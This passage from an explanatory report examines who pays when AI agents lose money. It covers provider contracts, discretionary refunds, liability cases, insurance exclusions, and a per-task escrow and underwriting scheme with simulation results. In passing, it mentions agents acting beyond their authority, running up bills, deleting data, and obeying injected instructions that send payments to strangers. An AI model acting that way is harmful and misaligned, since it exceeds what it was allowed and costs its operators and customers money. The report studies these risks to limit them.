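Practising the shutdown also shows what else depends on those credentials. If the wholesaler's website uses the same key as its payment agent, staff may hesitate to cancel it, and the loss continues. With separate keys, they can stop the agent at once, and at worst some suppliers wait a few hours for their money.

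### Official and industry guidance

National cyber agencies and the Frontier Model Forum broadly agree that monitoring cannot replace restrictions on what an agent may do. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits outside the model that no text can override. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend narrow permissions and human approval before high-impact actions.

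The Forum also recommends that people confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it has more doubts about how well they can do this. It considers reviewing every output impractical when many agents work in parallel and share information. It points out that monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy. For example, a complete record of an office assistant's work could contain much of the confidential material that the company wants to protect.

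The guidance differs more on who should act. The Forum divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers and users, and asks them to weigh security against convenience. The NCSC puts more of the burden on the deploying organisation, advising it not to use an agent it cannot understand, monitor or contain. The operator in the DN42 case learned of the spending a day late, and so would not have met this standard.

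## Who bears the loss

Contracts, law and insurance determine who pays when an agent loses money. For any incident,

gross loss = amount recovered + operator's share + customers' share + provider's share + insurers' share

The operator is the company that runs the agent, and the provider supplies the model or the computing. Binance used its own money to replace its customers' assets, so the operator bore the unrecovered losses. When credits were stolen from METR, the provider bore the loss because it had given them away for free. Unless the provider donates the credits or waives the charge, its contract requires the account holder to pay almost all of a usage charge.

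### Charges under the providers' contracts

The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026, version of 1 June) makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except activity that AWS caused by breaching the agreement. Customers are therefore responsible for requests made by a thief or by their own AI agent. The agreement mentions "agents" alongside contractors, probably in the older legal sense of representatives, but an AI agent's requests are activity under the account whichever sense is meant.

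The limits on liability favour AWS. Neither side owes the other for lost profits, and neither side's liability can exceed what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, with a few exceptions that include usage fees. If the bicycle wholesaler spends $200 a month on a service, it can usually recover at most $2,400 from AWS, but it owes all of a $50,000 bill that a thief runs up.

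Google Cloud's terms similarly make customers responsible for all activities under their accounts, according to text quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause that makes fees non-refundable unless the agreement expressly provides otherwise.

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions", defined as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, made business customers responsible for the fees their accounts incurred.

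Under terms like these, a company owes the same amount whether a thief used its key, an injected instruction kept its agent running, or the agent rented too many servers by mistake.

### Refunds at the provider's discretion

A provider can still waive a bill that the customer owes. Three developers in Mexico asked Google to do this after someone stole their Gemini key. According to Tom's Hardware, Google indicated in its first replies that the charges would probably stand, citing its "Shared Responsibility Model", under which the provider secures its own systems and customers secure their accounts. The developers' net loss depends on Google's final decision, which neither side has made public.

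Posts on Google's developer forum describe mixed results for customers who dispute charges. *Gemini API Billing Spike ($213)* reports that Google billed a developer for models that did not appear anywhere in the app's code, then confirmed that the use was unauthorised but refused a refund. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* reports that an organisation's dispute over a key created for Google Maps in 2018 was still open after two months. But in *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer says they posted on the forum because Google's staff had helped to resolve similar cases.

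Refunds do not seem to follow fault closely. AWS cut the DN42 operator's bill by 71%, although the operator's own agent had rented the servers. Google refused to refund $213 in charges for usage it accepted was someone else's. These cases can't be used to estimate how often providers give refunds, because customers who get a quick refund have little reason to complain in public.

Google has made a firmer promise about a similar crime. Weiss (2023), in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*, reports an offer to customers whose accounts attackers use for crypto mining. In both crimes, the victim is billed for computing that an intruder used. However, there is no sign that Google extended the offer to stolen model use.

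Waiving a bill usually costs the provider less than it saves the customer. If running the models costs 40% of the list price, cancelling the Mexican team's $82,314 bill would cost Google about $33,000. A provider that always paid would also have a strong reason to offer hard limits and detect theft early. But customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and some would report their own use as theft.

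### Responsibility to customers and other outsiders

A company's contract with a model provider does not determine what the company owes to people its AI system harms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

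The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. The case also concerned wrong information, not an unauthorised payment. Still, if a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, it would be odd if it were not responsible when its agent sends that customer's money to a stranger.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, warns brokers in its 2026 oversight report about agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The warning covers what brokers should supervise, but not who repays a client. Ordinary negligence and contract law still applies when an agent loses a user's money, so Lichtenberg's claim that nobody currently has to repay the user is too broad. However, the user may have to go to court to find out how that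 law applies.

### What insurers exclude

A company can pass some of its share of a loss to an insurer, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. A general liability policy covers certain kinds of harm that others claim a company caused. In January, Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, released three optional generative AI exclusions for these policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each exclusion removes from coverage.

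| ISO form | Cover removed when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some violations of privacy. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including code. That definition is broad enough to include an agent's tool calls, and probably faulty software that a model wrote. The form sets no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed to the harm. In a case like the Binance theft, where an AI tool was one of several causes, an insurer and its client could argue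 for years about whether the harm arose out of the tool.

According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk intended the exclusion forms to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". The forms would probably have made no difference to most of the losses at Bankr, METR or PocketOS. General liability policies cover harms such as bodily injury and libel, so they were unlikely to pay for stolen crypto tokens or compute bills. The exclusions matter more when an agent leaks personal data and the people affected sue.

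An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 could do more damage to companies that run agents. It applies to errors and omissions cover, which pays when clients claim over faulty professional services, and to cover for directors and fiduciaries. Insurance Journal reports that it removes cover for liability arising from any use or development of AI, including a breach of a legal duty concerning AI. If the car-rental firms had sued PocketOS over their missing bookings, an exclusion like Berkley's could have left PocketOS without the errors and omissions cover it would have needed.

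It is unclear how many policies now contain such exclusions. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He argued that exclusions help keep cover available, because an underwriter who cannot exclude a new risk may refuse to insure the client. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly but thought some would cover AI for an additional premium.

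### Where other policies might pay

Insurance policies that do not mention AI may cover it by default, which insurers call silent cover. Fenwick, a law firm, says cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology errors and omissions policies could cover software failures. Insurers are now replacing this ambiguity with explicit terms. Some grant AI cover, but Fenwick says exclusions are more common. Crime policies, which cover theft, may overlap with cyber policies when an attacker steals money through an agent.

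| Loss | Policy that might respond | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction makes an agent pay a stranger | Crime or cyber | Whether a payment by the company's own agent is theft |
| Agent exposes customers' data | Cyber | Whether an AI exclusion applies |
| Agent deletes clients' data | Technology errors and omissions | Whether an AI exclusion applies |
| Thief runs up a model bill | Cyber or crime | Whether the policy covers charges for stolen services |
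| Agent runs up its own bill | Possibly none | Whether the bill is a loss or a business expense |

Whether these policies would cover such losses depends on their wording. The Lobstar Wilde loss would be especially hard to insure under a crime policy, because the agent gave the crypto tokens to someone who had only asked for money.

Insurers seldom repay even a covered loss in full. Suppose a thief uses the wholesaler's key to run up an $80,000 bill, and the provider waives $20,000. The wholesaler's cyber policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $25,000 limit for stolen services. Subtracting the deductible from the remaining $60,000 leaves $50,000, which exceeds the limit, so the insurer pays $25,000. The wholesaler bears the other $35,000, and the provider forgoes the $20,000 it waived.

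### A guarantee for each transaction

An annual policy must cover everything an agent might do in a year. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes insuring one task at a time instead. Researchers from several companies and universities, including the start-up T54 Labs, developed its Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source set of rules for holding funds and paying claims.

In one example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee goes into an escrow vault, an account that neither side can empty alone. The agent's provider receives it only after an evaluator has checked the result against a signed agreement. For a task such as writing a report, escrow is the only protection, because the user risks only the fee.

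The $10 is harder to protect because the agent needs it before anyone can check the result. An underwriter therefore assesses the risk, charges the user a premium of 20 cents, and requires the agent's provider to lock $1 in a collateral vault. If the exchange fails in a way the agreement covers, the user files a claim and the provider can lose the collateral. The underwriter pays the user's loss up to the policy limit, from its own treasury or an optional reserve vault. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the user must sign to accept the whole risk before the task can proceed.

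Hua and colleagues test the idea with a simple pricing rule:

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, M the money at risk, D the collateral and λ the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. For a $10,000 exchange with a 2% chance of failure, $1,000 of collateral and a 20% margin, the premium is $216.

One simulation ran 5,000 tasks with an average failure rate of 15%. With exact risk estimates and no margin, users bought cover for 44.6% of tasks and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended with a $1,412 deficit. With a 100% margin, the underwriter stayed solvent, but users bought cover for only 12.6% of tasks and their average loss fell by only 24%.

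The 61% overstates the benefit because the simulation does not count premiums as part of users' losses. Insured users swapped an occasional large loss for a regular small one, which may be worthwhile, but much of the money paid out to them came from their own premiums. Under Hua and colleagues' formula, an underwriter with exact estimates and no margin breaks even on average, so the $1,412 deficit was bad luck in one run. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that an underwriter needs a margin. A real underwriter needs one anyway, to pay its staff and survive such runs.

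When the simulated underwriter recognised none of the risky tasks, it charged almost nothing and ended with a deficit of $67,483. Users' losses fell most, by up to 91%, when it made errors of this kind, but only because it kept paying claims after its money had run out. A real underwriter would stop paying, and users would bear the remaining losses.

### Correlated failures, false claims and scarce data

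Every simulated task fails independently of the others, whereas real agents often share a model. A page that deceives one of them may deceive thousands on the same day. Suppose an underwriter insures 10,000 payments of $100, each with a 1% chance of failing and no collateral. It expects to pay out $10,000 and, with a 20% margin, collects $12,000. The standard deviation of the total payout, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

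M × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of payments and ρ is the correlation between any two failures. If failures are independent, this comes to about $1,000, and the $2,000 margin will usually absorb it. With a correlation of only 0.01, it rises to about $10,000, and an unremarkable bad year bankrupts an underwriter without large reserves. The proposal allows for a reserve vault but does not require one.

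The simulation also leaves out fraud, since the true outcome of each task is always known. In practice, a user and an agent's provider could collude. If the provider diverted the $10,000 in the exchange above to an account the pair controlled, they would still have the money, and the user could also claim $10,000 in compensation. After losing the $1,000 of collateral and the $216 premium, they would be $8,784 ahead. Signed receipts would prove that the transfer took place, but not that the user had no part in the fraud.

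Requiring $10,000 of collateral would remove the profit, but few honest providers could afford to post collateral equal to the amount they handle. Hua and colleagues assume that 90% of providers would post a negligible amount and only 10% the full sum. They leave strategic behaviour to later research.

They think the main obstacle is estimating risk, not moving the money. Incident catalogues don't include failure rates, and lawsuits are no better a guide. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related cases rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, but the categories it lists are patents, copyright and misuse of personal data.

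Testing an agent directly takes a long time when failures are rare. By the formula Wang and colleagues used in their replications, an agent would have to complete about 3,800 tasks without harm before an underwriter could put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of harm at 0.1%. The developer might well replace the model before the test ended, and a test without attackers would reveal little about prompt injection.

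False alarms make rare risks expensive to insure. In the simulation's error model, an underwriter that wrongly flags 5% of sound tasks estimates a true 1% risk at almost 6%. It would then demand too much collateral or charge too high a premium, and careful users would go uninsured.

An underwriter who cannot estimate the chance of a failure may still be able to limit its size. If the wholesaler's agent can send any sum to anyone, a single forged invoice might cost $60,000. At a pessimistic guess of one such loss every twenty years, the expected cost is $3,000 a year. If the bank enforces a $5,000 daily limit and the bookkeeper checks the payments every evening, a single loss should not exceed $5,000, and the expected cost falls to $250 a year.
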